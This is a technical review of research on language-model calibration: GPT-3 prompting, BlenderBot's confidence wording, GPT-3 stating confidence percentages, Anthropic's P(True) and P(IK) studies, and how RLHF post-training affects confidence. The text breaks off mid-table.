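The number of solved examples in the prompt affected accuracy and calibration differently. These are the results for token probability on Natural Questions.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 11.7 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 38.3 | 13.4 | 0.210 |
| 8 | 38.8 | 24.4 | 0.255 |
| 16 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 0.233 |
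| 64 | 42.8 | 13.4 | 0.221 |

Accuracy rises at every step, while the ECE doubles and then falls to slightly above its starting value. The peak at eight may be due to the particular examples in that prompt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also found in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* that examples in the prompt could improve a model's performance while its calibration stayed poor.

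On MMLU, including five examples in the prompt improved both calibration and accuracy. But that comparison starts from a prompt with no examples, whereas Si and colleagues start from two. The first few examples may help mainly by showing the model what kind of answer to give. If so, adding more would improve calibration less. Neither experiment tests this explanation.

The source of the examples mattered less. With examples from Natural Questions in the prompt, GPT-3's ECE on TriviaQA was 1.6, lower than the 3.8 with TriviaQA's own examples. On HotpotQA, the same switch lowered ECE only from 25.0 to 24.1. DPR-BERT, trained on Natural Questions, had an ECE of 29.4 on that dataset, 33.1 on TriviaQA and 45.7 on HotpotQA. This increase resembles what happened to BERT and RoBERTa on unfamiliar text. Prompting may avoid the problem because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

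### Why the two papers disagree less than they seem to

Hendrycks and colleagues called GPT-3 uncalibrated, while the later paper recommends using its confidence to decide which answers to trust. Much of the disagreement comes from what each compares GPT-3 with. Hendrycks and colleagues measured it against perfect calibration, and by that standard it also did badly on two of the three question sets in the later paper. The favourable results concern its advantage over DPR-BERT and how well its confidence ranks its answers, neither of which the MMLU test measured.

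Calibration also depends on the task. With the same model and the same measure of confidence, the ECE ranged from 3.8 on TriviaQA to 25.0 on HotpotQA. MMLU mixes recall with law and calculation, so large differences between its subjects are unsurprising. A model's accuracy on a task does not reliably indicate how well calibrated it will be. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models, including the original GPT-3, and found that more accurate models tended to be better calibrated on OpenbookQA but worse calibrated on HellaSWAG.

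The two papers also used different models, both called GPT-3. In another experiment, Si and colleagues gave two versions 16 example question pairs from Quora and then tested them on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models trained on such data. The later version, code-davinci-002, was right 73.7% of the time, and text-davinci-001, an earlier version with 175 billion parameters, was right 42.4% of the time. They didn't compare the two versions' calibration, so it is unclear how much of the better ranking came from the newer model.

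Finally, the probability of a letter measures something different from the probability of a written answer or the agreement among ten attempts. Agreement gave a lower ECE than token probability on Natural Questions, but an ECE three times as high on TriviaQA. Neither paper tested the original GPT-3 on the same questions with all three measures, so the effect of the measure can't be separated from the effect of the model from their results.

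## Confidence put into words by BlenderBot and GPT-3 (2022)

Chatbot users rarely see token probabilities, only sentences, which may open with "I'm not sure, but" or present a mistake as fact. Two peer-reviewed studies from 2022 tested whether the confidence a model expressed in words matched its accuracy, and whether training could improve the match. One examined BlenderBot's ordinary replies to trivia questions, and the other taught GPT-3 to state its confidence in its arithmetic answers as a percentage or a word.

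### How often BlenderBot's confident replies were right

BlenderBot is a Facebook chatbot pretrained on text from the discussion site Reddit and then fine-tuned on conversations. This training rewards imitating what people write, but doesn't specifically reward expressing doubt when a reply is likely to be wrong. When asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier, BlenderBot answered, "Feathers, because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material."

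Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*, gave TriviaQA questions to the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, which had to answer from memory. Crowdworkers labelled whether each reply admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty, answered confidently or ignored the question. They also gave it one of four grades for correctness, which the researchers merged into right and wrong. A right answer with a false detail added still counted as right.

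Three people labelled each test reply, and the majority label was final. In a validation sample, all three agreed on whether the reply was right 94% of the time but on its confidence only 44% of the time, though at least two agreed on confidence 98% of the time. Much of the difficulty came from replies of the form "I don't know, but I know that...", which fit two of the labels.

BlenderBot answered 29.45% of the questions confidently, and only about 14% of those answers were right. On the 3,793 questions the researchers kept for their final comparison, the figures were 28.0% and 13.7%. Overall accuracy was 4.8%, so the replies expressing doubt or ignorance must have been right about 1.4% of the time.

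Mielke and colleagues call this poor calibration, and BlenderBot was indeed severely overconfident, since its confident answers were wrong six times out of seven. But those answers were still about ten times as likely to be right as the others. Treating tone as a confidence score with two levels, confident or not, gives an AUROC of about 0.77, so BlenderBot's wording carried useful information about which answers were right.

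That figure probably makes BlenderBot look better than it was, because many of its hedged replies contained no answer. When asked how many von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*, it said it wasn't sure and then named a novelist. Labellers gave about 74% of all replies in the validation sample the grade for absurd, unrelated or missing answers. BlenderBot's tone may therefore have separated attempts at an answer from evasions better than it separated good attempts from bad ones, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

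### Making the tone follow the chance of being right

The researchers' remedy combines a classifier, which estimates how likely a reply is to be right, with a version of BlenderBot whose tone they can make more or less confident.

The classifier takes as input BlenderBot's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes while processing the question and writing the reply. The researchers trained it on 50,000 TriviaQA questions and BlenderBot's replies to them. A program marked a reply as right if it contained one of the accepted answers. Most of the classifier's estimates were low, which was appropriate because BlenderBot's accuracy was 4.8%. Only 28 test replies received an estimate above 0.5, and half of those were right. The highest estimate, 0.78, went to the correct reply that the pancreas produces insulin.

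To control the tone, the researchers fine-tuned BlenderBot on 25,000 questions, each with a control token that marked one of the three levels of confidence. The token matched the tone of the reply that the model had to reproduce, so the model learned to connect the two. At this stage, changing the tone often changed the answer too. With the confident token, only 56.81% of BlenderBot's originally correct answers stayed correct.

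A second round of fine-tuning added the original reply to the input, along with a marker for whether the new reply should keep its content. The share of correct replies that stayed correct rose to 88.46%. Labellers judged 96% of replies with the confident marker to be confident, compared with about 1% of replies with either of the other two tone markers.

In the finished system, BlenderBot first writes a reply, and the classifier estimates the chance that the reply is right. The system selects the confident marker if the estimate is above 0.375 and the marker for uncertainty otherwise. The controlled model then rewrites the reply in that tone. The researchers chose 0.375 because it made the confident replies most accurate on 1,000 questions, which the results below exclude. For example, BlenderBot had stated as fact that frogmouths, which are birds, "are a type of amphisbaenia that live in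 freshwater". The system changed this to "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish."

| | Original BlenderBot | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Confident replies | 1,062 (28.0%) | 72 (1.9%) |
| Replies expressing uncertainty | 1,442 (38.0%) | 3,258 (85.9%) |
| Replies admitting ignorance | 1,198 (31.6%) | 456 (12.0%) |
| Off-topic replies | 91 (2.4%) | 7 (0.2%) |
| Accuracy of confident replies | 13.7% | 38.9% |
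| Accuracy of all replies | 4.8% | 5.1% |

The remedy almost tripled the accuracy of confident replies, but the system then gave very few of them. About 145 of the 182 right answers had a confident tone before the remedy, compared with only 28 of about 193 afterwards. The two-level AUROC fell from 0.77 to about 0.57, mainly because nearly all replies now had the same tone, so most pairs of right and wrong answers tied. A lower threshold would have let more right answers sound confident, at some loss of accuracy. The remedy is more useful to someone who mainly wants to avoid confident mistakes than to someone who wants to find the right answers.

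Some of the gain may also come from sounding confident less often. When the researchers used the uncertainty marker for every question, 0.7% of the replies still sounded confident, and 22.2% of those (probably 6 of 27) were right. With so few replies, the difference between 22.2% and the remedy's 38.9% is less than two standard errors, although the paper reports it as highly significant.

BlenderBot's figures provide little evidence of how overconfident a better-informed model would be. A chatbot that is right 5% of the time is overconfident almost whenever it sounds sure, whereas the later GPT-3 model in the previous section answered about 73% of its TriviaQA questions correctly. The researchers also tested the version of BlenderBot that people found most engaging, which had to write at least 20 tokens and so could not reply with only "I don't know". The classifier was trained on TriviaQA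 questions and tested only on TriviaQA questions, so the study doesn't show that it would work on medical or legal ones.

### Teaching GPT-3 to state a percentage

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, tested stated confidence on unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to follow each answer with a figure such as "Confidence: 61%". GPT-3's answers stayed fixed, so only the confidence could improve.

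Fine-tuning needs examples of the right output, and nobody knows the right confidence for a single answer. The researchers used GPT-3's accuracy on similar questions instead. They divided arithmetic into about 100 types by operation, number of digits and number format. For a type $T$, they measured the share of right answers $\hat{p}_T$ in a random sample and gave every question of that type the same target:

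$$\text{target} = \lfloor 100\,\hat{p}_T \rfloor\,\%$$

If GPT-3 gets 59% of the additions of a certain size right, for instance, the target confidence is 59% for all its answers to them, including the wrong ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce poor targets. Even "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target, because GPT-3 fails on most two-digit multiplications.

The targets also discourage the model from giving different confidences to right and wrong answers of the same type. Suppose GPT-3 gets one of two similar questions right. Ideally, it would give 100% confidence to the right answer and 0% to the wrong one, for a Brier score of 0, but both targets are 50%, so training penalizes those confidences. The researchers noticed that the Brier score on the training questions stopped improving while the model was still getting closer to its targets, so they stopped training after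 about 2,700 examples. If a model matched the targets exactly, its confidence would show only which types of question are hard.

In another version, GPT-3 chose one of five words, each covering 20 percentage points of confidence. Ordered words such as "low" and "high" worked slightly worse than arbitrary names, so the reported results use "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". These results show that GPT-3 could learn a five-step scale, but they are little evidence of how it used ordinary expressions of doubt.

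The test, called CalibratedMath, has 21 arithmetic tasks in three groups. GPT-3 trained on Add-subtract, which also includes rounding and number sequences. Multiply-divide introduces new operations and is somewhat harder. Multi-answer has questions with many right answers, such as "any prime number below 208", and is much easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy was 65% on these tasks and 21% on Add-subtract. So to stay calibrated, the model had to raise its confidence substantially on questions unlike those it had trained on.

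### Stated confidence against token probability

The table compares the two kinds of stated confidence with two other measures. One is the token probability of GPT-3's answer, which needed no training. The other is a version of P(True) that the researchers fine-tuned on the same questions, with each answer labeled right or wrong. ECE is in percentage points, and each bin holds the same number of answers. The first constant is the confidence that scored best on the training questions. The second is the true accuracy on each test set, calculated from the paper's figures.

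| | Multi-answer, Brier | Multi-answer, ECE | Multiply-divide, Brier | Multiply-divide, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.220 | 16.4 | 0.155 | 19.0 |
| Stated word | 0.290 | 24.0 | 0.127 | 10.6 |
| Token probability | 0.374 | 33.7 | 0.104 | 9.4 |
| Fine-tuned P(True) | 0.337 | 38.4 | 0.117 | 7.1 |
| Constant from training | 0.341 | 31.1 | 0.153 | 8.5 |
| Constant equal to true accuracy | 0.244 | 0 | 0.146 | 0 |

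On Multi-answer, the stated percentage was clearly the best of the methods tested, though still too low. Token probability is at a disadvantage there because it is split among the right answers, as it was among different wordings in the earlier tests. Fine-tuned P(True) doesn't have this problem but was also badly underconfident. It had been trained on questions that GPT-3 mostly got wrong.

On Multiply-divide, where each question has one right answer, the order reverses. Token probability had the lowest Brier score without any training, and the stated percentage had twice the ECE of token probability. The stated percentage also did slightly worse than giving the same confidence for every question, although Lin and colleagues describe stated confidence as generalizing well to both sets.

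The paper gives no score for GPT-3's stated confidence on Add-subtract questions after training on them, only a calibration curve and a remark that calibration was much better than on the shifted sets. The closest figures come from a second experiment, which trained GPT-3 on Multiply-divide and tested it on Add-subtract. ECE was 9.9 for the stated percentage, 6.8 for the stated word and 14.3 for token probability. But token probability had the best Brier score, at 0.155, compared with 0.170 for the percentage and 0.164 for the word, which suggests that it better separated right answers from wrong ones.

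In the second experiment, the ECE of the stated percentage on Multi-answer rose to 40.7, worse than token probability's 33.7. Only the stated word, at 30.2, did better than token probability. GPT-3's accuracy is above 50% on few types of question in Multiply-divide, so its training included few high percentages. Lin and colleagues suspect that it could only write percentages it had seen in training. If so, the choice of training questions limited how much confidence it could express.

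The paper reports no AUROC, but its scores allow a rough check of whether stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Subtracting the squared ECE from the Brier score gives an approximate upper limit on refinement, the part of the score that recalibration can't remove. On Multiply-divide, this limit is about 0.12 for the stated percentage and 0.10 for token probability. Confidence with no information about individual answers would have a refinement of 0.146. Stated confidence therefore carried some information, even where its ECE was poor. Much of that information may be about types of question rather than individual answers, because of how the researchers built the targets.

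### How much the models' internal states revealed

According to both studies, the models already held information about their own accuracy that their ordinary wording did not convey. The evidence for BlenderBot is weaker than the classifier's ECE of 0.018 suggests, because giving every reply a 5% chance of being right would also produce a low ECE. The average log loss, the training loss described earlier, is more informative. It was 0.165 for the classifier and about 0.193 for the constant 5% estimate, so the hidden states did help to predict which replies were right.

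BlenderBot's hidden states may not have been necessary, though. A separate BERT model that read only the words scored 0.164. A classifier limited to BlenderBot's hidden states for the question scored 0.180, about half the improvement. BlenderBot did badly on questions beginning with "Who" or "Which", for example, and an outside observer could learn that from its record. The experiment shows that BlenderBot's mistakes were partly predictable, but not that it had any special access to information about them.

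Lin and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in GPT-3 by fitting a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its Brier scores, 0.297 on Multi-answer and 0.177 on Multiply-divide, were worse than those of GPT-3's stated confidence, whether given as a word or a percentage. On Multiply-divide, however, its ECE was slightly better than that of the stated percentage, at 18.5 against 19.0. Lin and colleagues compare the model only with the stated word, which had a better ECE on that task.

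Lin and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal representation of a question and answer. It scored 0.140 on Multiply-divide (lower is better), only slightly better than the 0.146 from using the true accuracy as the confidence for every question. The representations came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to compare the meanings of texts, so they may differ from those of the model that gave the answers. Lin and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

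A third experiment used no fine-tuning. With 50 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3's stated confidence was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning on thousands, though here the researchers averaged the five most probable confidence figures instead of taking the one GPT-3 would write. Fifty examples cover few of the question types, so the model probably drew on something it had learned in pretraining. The token probabilities on Multiply-divide also suggest this, since they separated right answers from wrong ones before anyone had trained GPT-3 to express confidence.

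These findings all concern short arithmetic questions, and Lin and colleagues note that their test sets did not differ much from the training set in content or format. They left history, biology, forecasting and chat to later work. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* has since used supervised fine-tuning to get models to express uncertainty in ordinary language. But in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) still found that models often miscommunicate their uncertainty.

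## Larger pretrained models and the format of the question (2022)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues, is the study researchers most often cite as evidence that calibration improved. It is a preprint from Anthropic, which also built the models tested. It reports that large models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions "when they are provided in the right format", a condition that matters a great deal.

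### Four models and one way of asking

The four models have 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They have the same design, and Anthropic pretrained them on 850 billion tokens of text, so differences between them should come mainly from size. Apart from a quick experiment with a chat version, the study covers only pretrained models.

The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, three smaller benchmarks and BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by many researchers. The prompt gives the question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and lists the options as "(A) Barack Obama", "(B) George Washington" and "(C) Michael Jackson". The model's confidence in Washington is the probability it gives to "(B)" coming next. In tests with solved examples, the researchers picked the examples at random from the other questions in the same benchmark.

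Their ten bins hold equal numbers of predictions, so the ECE is a plain average of the ten gaps.

### Calibration improved with size, examples and letters

In almost all cases, the larger models had a lower ECE. Calibration was typically good without solved examples and improved with five. The largest models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were hard for them, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The study shows these trends in charts but gives no ECE values in its text, so the size of the change is less clear than its direction.

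A model can also be poorly calibrated on single tasks even when its curve for all of BIG-bench is good, since overconfidence on one task can cancel underconfidence on another. The appendix shows fairly poor calibration on several large tasks. Like Jiang and colleagues' curves, these also include the options that the model rejected, so a rising curve doesn't necessarily mean that the model's more confident answers are more often right.

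Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) across the BIG-bench tasks, so high accuracy on a task did not indicate that the model's confidence on that task was reliable.

By default, BIG-bench lists each option after the word "choice:", and the model has to write out the text of the one it picks. Calibration was clearly poorer in this format than when the model answered with a letter. One likely reason is the competition between wordings described earlier. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" compete for probability when the answer is written out, but both correspond to the letter "(B)". An option of four tokens can lose probability to other wordings at each token, while a letter can lose it only once.

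The researchers also call it crucial that the model sees the options before it chooses. That is plausible, but the comparison with the default format tests only the effect of answering with a letter, because the model sees the options in both formats.

Answering by letter works poorly for some models. Liang and colleagues gave six models the same questions in different formats. On OpenbookQA, OPT, a pretrained model from Meta with 175 billion parameters, was right 30.9% of the time when the prompt listed all the options and it answered by letter. Scoring each option in a separate prompt raised its accuracy to 44.6%, and also correcting for how probable each option's wording was to begin with raised it to 58.6%. For a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, the corresponding figures were 69.6%, 44.4% and 55.8%. On three benchmarks, the letter format gave the Anthropic model its highest accuracy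 and the other five models their lowest.

The Anthropic model in that test had further training to follow instructions, which may be why it handled the exam format. These figures measure accuracy, and a model that does little better than guessing can still be well calibrated if its confidence is equally low. But given these figures, it is risky to assume that other companies' pretrained models would have gained as much from lettered answer options as Anthropic's did.

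### "None of the above"

A model choosing among three presidents only has to find Washington more plausible than the other two, without judging whether he is the right answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested this harder judgement by replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above". On MMLU, they replaced option (D), and they considered the changed question sensible in the vast majority of cases.

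Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and giving it five or twenty solved examples did not correct this.

Such a bias affects the confidence in every option, because the four confidences must add up to 100%. Suppose "none of the above", option (D), is right for 25% of the questions, but the model gives it an average confidence of 10%. The other three options then have a combined average confidence of 90%, although one of them is right only 75% of the time. The model is underconfident in (D) by 15 percentage points and overconfident in the other three by 15 points in total.

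The good results with ordinary options therefore show that the models could weigh given answers against each other. They are weaker evidence that the models could recognize when all the given answers were wrong, which is closer to what a user needs when a model writes its own answer.

### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was true, one answer at a time, and measured P(True), the probability that the model gave to "True". They first used answers written by people, taking the right option and one random wrong option from every BIG-bench question, so exactly half of the proposed answers were true. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

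The researchers then asked the models about answers the models had generated themselves. They expected this to be harder, because a model tends to rate its own answers as plausible, including the wrong ones. The questions came from TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada (passages with a missing word), GSM8k (mathematical word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

Without examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. On arithmetic, it was above 50% for almost every answer, right or wrong. The 52-billion-parameter model still tended to give noticeably higher P(True) to its right answers than to its wrong ones, so the poor calibration was largely due to how the numbers were scaled. With twenty examples from the same task, calibration was much better, but AUROC improved little.

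One possible explanation is that the examples told the model how often to expect a right answer. Suppose P(True) is calibrated on a test where half of the proposed answers are true, and the model then judges a set of its own answers of which a share $r$ is right. If the right and wrong answers look as different from each other as before, the correct new confidence $p'$ follows from the old one, $p$, by

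$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $r = 0.2$, the right side is 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58, and $p'$ is about 0.37. A model that still assigns 0.7 is badly overconfident. Correcting the error multiplies the odds of every answer by the same number, so the ranking of the answers and the AUROC don't change.

The "zero-shot" prompt fits this explanation because it contained six worked examples written by the researchers, three with right answers and three with wrong ones, which could suggest to a model that about half of all answers are right. The study does not test this, and the twenty examples may have helped in other ways.

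Showing the model alternative answers also helped. The researchers sampled five answers to the same question from the model, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and asked it whether a particular one was true. This improved P(True) considerably on short answers but less on programs and word problems. Combining brainstormed answers with twenty examples gave the best Brier scores on every task.

P(True) was already useful for choosing which answers to keep. Answers from the largest model with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. The comparison between sizes isn't quite like for like, because each model judged its own answers. When models judged each other's answers, larger models were better judges, but their own answers were harder for models of every size to sort into right and wrong.

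The researchers sampled 200 answers per question and measured how much they varied. On trivia questions, varied answers were a sign that the model was wrong. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, variation became a less reliable sign of error as models grew, because larger models often wrote several different programs that all worked.

### Predicting whether the model can answer

P(IK), short for "I know", is a confidence figure for a question before the model has answered it. Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer to each model and trained the layer and the model together. For every training question, they sampled 30 answers and marked them. If a share $f$ of them was right, the training loss for a predicted confidence $p$ is

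$$L = -f\log p - (1-f)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = f$. A question with 20 right answers out of 30 thus has a target of 0.67. Lin and colleagues had given every arithmetic question of a type the same target, whereas these targets differ from one question to the next. But P(IK) can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because it doesn't depend on the answer.

The table shows the results for the 52-billion-parameter model. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right, and AUROC is the chance that a known question has a higher P(IK) than an unknown one. The four training tasks are all those in the table except GSM8k.

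| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

P(IK) worked well and was well calibrated on new trivia questions, but how much of this carried over to other tasks varied widely. On arithmetic, a model trained only on trivia ranked the questions very well by whether it could answer them, but its probabilities were inaccurate. Its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic.

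On Lambada, P(IK) ranked the questions poorly, and its values were also inaccurate. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a confidence of 0.5 on every question would have scored. The researchers attribute this to a P(IK) that was low for every passage. If it had been exactly 0 throughout, the Brier score would equal the share of questions the model knew, so the model could probably complete at least 43% of the passages despite their low P(IK).

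GSM8k is the strictest test, because neither version had trained on it. Training on four tasks instead of one improved the ranking there, raising the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752. But the confidence scores were still unreliable, because the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, though nobody had trained the model for this. The largest model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. On GSM8k, hints raised P(IK), and longer hints raised it more. Wrong hints also raised it somewhat, though less than good ones.

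A high AUROC might only mean that P(IK) detects hard questions, which any model could learn to do. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. Among the TriviaQA questions that only one model answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on those A got right and 0.408 on those B got right. B's average was 0.477 on the questions B got right and 0.409 on those A got right. Each model was about 6 percentage points more confident on the questions it could answer.

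They also trained each model to predict the other's results. The two models were equally good at predicting what A knew (AUROC 0.863 for both), but B was better than A at predicting what B knew (0.872 against 0.846). Most of what P(IK) learned was apparently about the questions, with a smaller part specific to the model. This is consistent with the BlenderBot study, in which a separate BERT model predicted the chatbot's mistakes as well as a classifier that read the chatbot's hidden states.

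### BIG-bench and Gopher

Two other projects reported similar results. One was BIG-bench. Srivastava and colleagues released its paper, *Beyond the Imitation Game*, in 2022 and published it in the peer-reviewed *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2023, according to the bibliography of *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). They tested a wide range of models on the BIG-bench tasks and, according to Kadavath and colleagues, found that calibration improves with model size. If those tests used BIG-bench's default format, the trend doesn't depend on labeling the answer options with letters.

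The other result comes from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on Gopher, a pretrained model with 280 billion parameters. Like the Anthropic study, it is a preprint by the model's developer. DeepMind tested Gopher on MMLU with five solved examples and lettered options, and took the most probable letter as the answer. Gopher was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, and DeepMind described it as well calibrated.

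That verdict is based on a chart with one point per subject, and the text gives no ECE. As with GPT-3, subject averages can't show whether the more confident answers within a subject are more often right. The chart covers only Gopher, not the smaller models DeepMind trained alongside it, so it gives no evidence of whether calibration changes with model size. The promising result may have mainly influenced method, since it led the Anthropic researchers to try different multiple-choice formats.

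### How much was size and how much was format?

In Anthropic's tests, both model size and question format affected calibration. Calibration improved from the smallest model to the largest in the same lettered format, and it got worse on the same tasks when the researchers removed the letters or added "none of the above" as an option. It is harder to say what explains the improvement over the models of 2021.

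Size can't be the whole explanation. The 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA was nearly as large as Anthropic's third model but had a substantial ECE on MMLU. Liang and colleagues tested a Cohere model with 52.4 billion parameters, about the size of Anthropic's largest. Its calibration error on HellaSwag was 0.341, even though it picked the right ending 81.1% of the time. Its error on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, was only 0.06.

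Answering by letter can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-3 answered MMLU by letter, and without solved examples its confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 points, depending on the subject. UnifiedQA was shown lettered options too. It had to write out the text of its answer, but it nearly always repeated an option word for word, so answering with "(B)" would probably have helped it only slightly.

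Two other changes may have contributed. UnifiedQA had been fine-tuned to answer questions, which can raise confidence, while Anthropic's main results concern models without such training. Including solved examples in the prompt also made a difference. With five examples, GPT-3's largest gap was not far above what chance could produce, so its reputation for poor calibration may be due as much to testing without examples as to any real difference from Gopher.

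Some of the benefit of size may come from higher accuracy. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compared three models of different sizes on 1,436 MMLU-Pro questions to which all three gave the same answer, so each was right 54.3% of the time. On these questions, the Brier score got worse as model size increased. This is weak evidence because it covers only three models, and the questions include only the mistakes that the larger models share with the smallest one.

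The gains on exam questions also may not extend to free writing. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared how uncertain pretrained models are while generating text with how well they predict real text. In a calibrated model, the two measures would match. The mismatch shrank slowly as models grew. At the rate the paper highlights, it would be only about a fifth smaller in a model ten times as large.

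The evidence best supports the view that lettered answer choices and solved examples let large models show good calibration, and that size improved it further. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test small and large pretrained models, including those of 2021, on the same questions in both formats, with the same number of examples and ECE calculated the same way. Here are made-up results for such a test.

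| | Answer in full text | Answer by letter |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Large model | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The total improvement, from the top left to the bottom right, is 0.20. Changing only the size gives 0.10, and changing only the format gives 0.05. The remaining 0.05 appears only when both change, because the large model gains more from letters than the small one does. If real models behave like this, no single percentage can describe how much of the improvement is due to size. Comparing UnifiedQA in 2021 with Anthropic's largest model in 2022 covers only two opposite corners of the table.

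## How training into a chat assistant changed confidence

Anthropic's good results in 2022 came from models trained only to predict text. Most people use assistants that have also gone through post-training. Companies usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the assistant learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. This last step no longer trains the assistant to match how often things occur in its data, so its token probabilities can become less well calibrated.

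### GPT-4 before and after

The best-known evidence is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU before and after post-training, using the probabilities the model gave the four answer letters as its confidence. The pretrained model's points lie almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007, while the post-trained model's lie well off it, with an ECE of 0.074.

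The ECE of 0.074 understates how overconfident the post-trained model was in the answers it chose, because these diagrams cover all four options, including the three that the model rejected. By the same rough estimate as for UnifiedQA, the post-trained model was about 15 percentage points too confident in its chosen answers, and the pretrained model only about 1 point.

OpenAI's report is not peer-reviewed, and it gives no details of the training method. It shows that calibration got worse during post-training, but not which step caused this.

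Even after chat training, GPT-4 could be better calibrated than older assistants. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the two models probably differ in more than size. GPT-4 may have been so well calibrated before chat training that it stayed ahead even after losing some of that calibration.

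### One temperature repaired most of the damage

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had seen the same problem a year earlier in a short experiment. Models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their raw scores by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

A temperature of 2.5 is a large correction. With two options, it lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.71 and one of 0.99 to 0.86. UnifiedQA needed a temperature of only about 1.1 on its ordinary test sets.

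Dividing the scores by 2.5 brought the curve close to the diagonal, which suggests that post-training had mostly preserved the order of the options. The division changes the probabilities but not which options are right, so accuracy must already have risen with confidence. If options with a probability of 0.99 had been right no more often than options with 0.70, the curve would have stayed flat after scaling.

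Kadavath and colleagues' reliability diagrams include the options a model rejected as well as the ones it chose, so they are weaker evidence about the answers it gives. An AUROC for the chosen answers would settle the matter.

### Why rewards push probabilities towards 0 and 1

Suppose a model faces many similar questions that it can't tell apart, each with two options, A and B, and A is right with probability $p=0.60$. The model has to use the same probability $q$ of answering A for all of them. When it is trained to predict the right answer, its average loss is lowest at $q=p$, as with P(IK). The model therefore does best by answering A with probability 0.60, which makes its token probabilities calibrated.

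Now suppose it earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Its average reward is

$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

Suppose answer A has a 0.60 chance of being right, answer B has a 0.40 chance, and a right answer receives a reward of 1 while a wrong one receives 0. If the model answers A with probability $q=0.60$ and B otherwise, its expected reward is 0.52. If it always answers A ($q=1$), its expected reward is 0.60. Always answering A is the best policy even when A is only slightly more likely than B to be right, so the probability that maximizes reward doesn't indicate how uncertain the answer is.

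Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, attribute the miscalibration of assistants to reinforcement learning. PPO and GRPO, two widely used algorithms, raise the probability of replies with a positive "advantage", which are those that receive more reward than expected. Repeated updates can turn a slight advantage into near-certainty. For instance, if each update multiplied the odds of answer A by 1.1, twenty updates would raise its probability from 0.60 to 0.91, and fifty would raise it to 0.99. Supervised fine-tuning instead pulls probabilities towards the frequencies in the training data.

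RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which limits this sharpening. It also helps to explain why one temperature could work so well. If the earlier model is calibrated and the training reaches its optimum, the new probability $q$ of an option with a true chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{k(2p-1)}$$

where $k$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. The table shows the effect for $k=3$, a value picked for illustration.

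| True chance of being right | Confidence after reward training | After scaling with $T=2.5$ |
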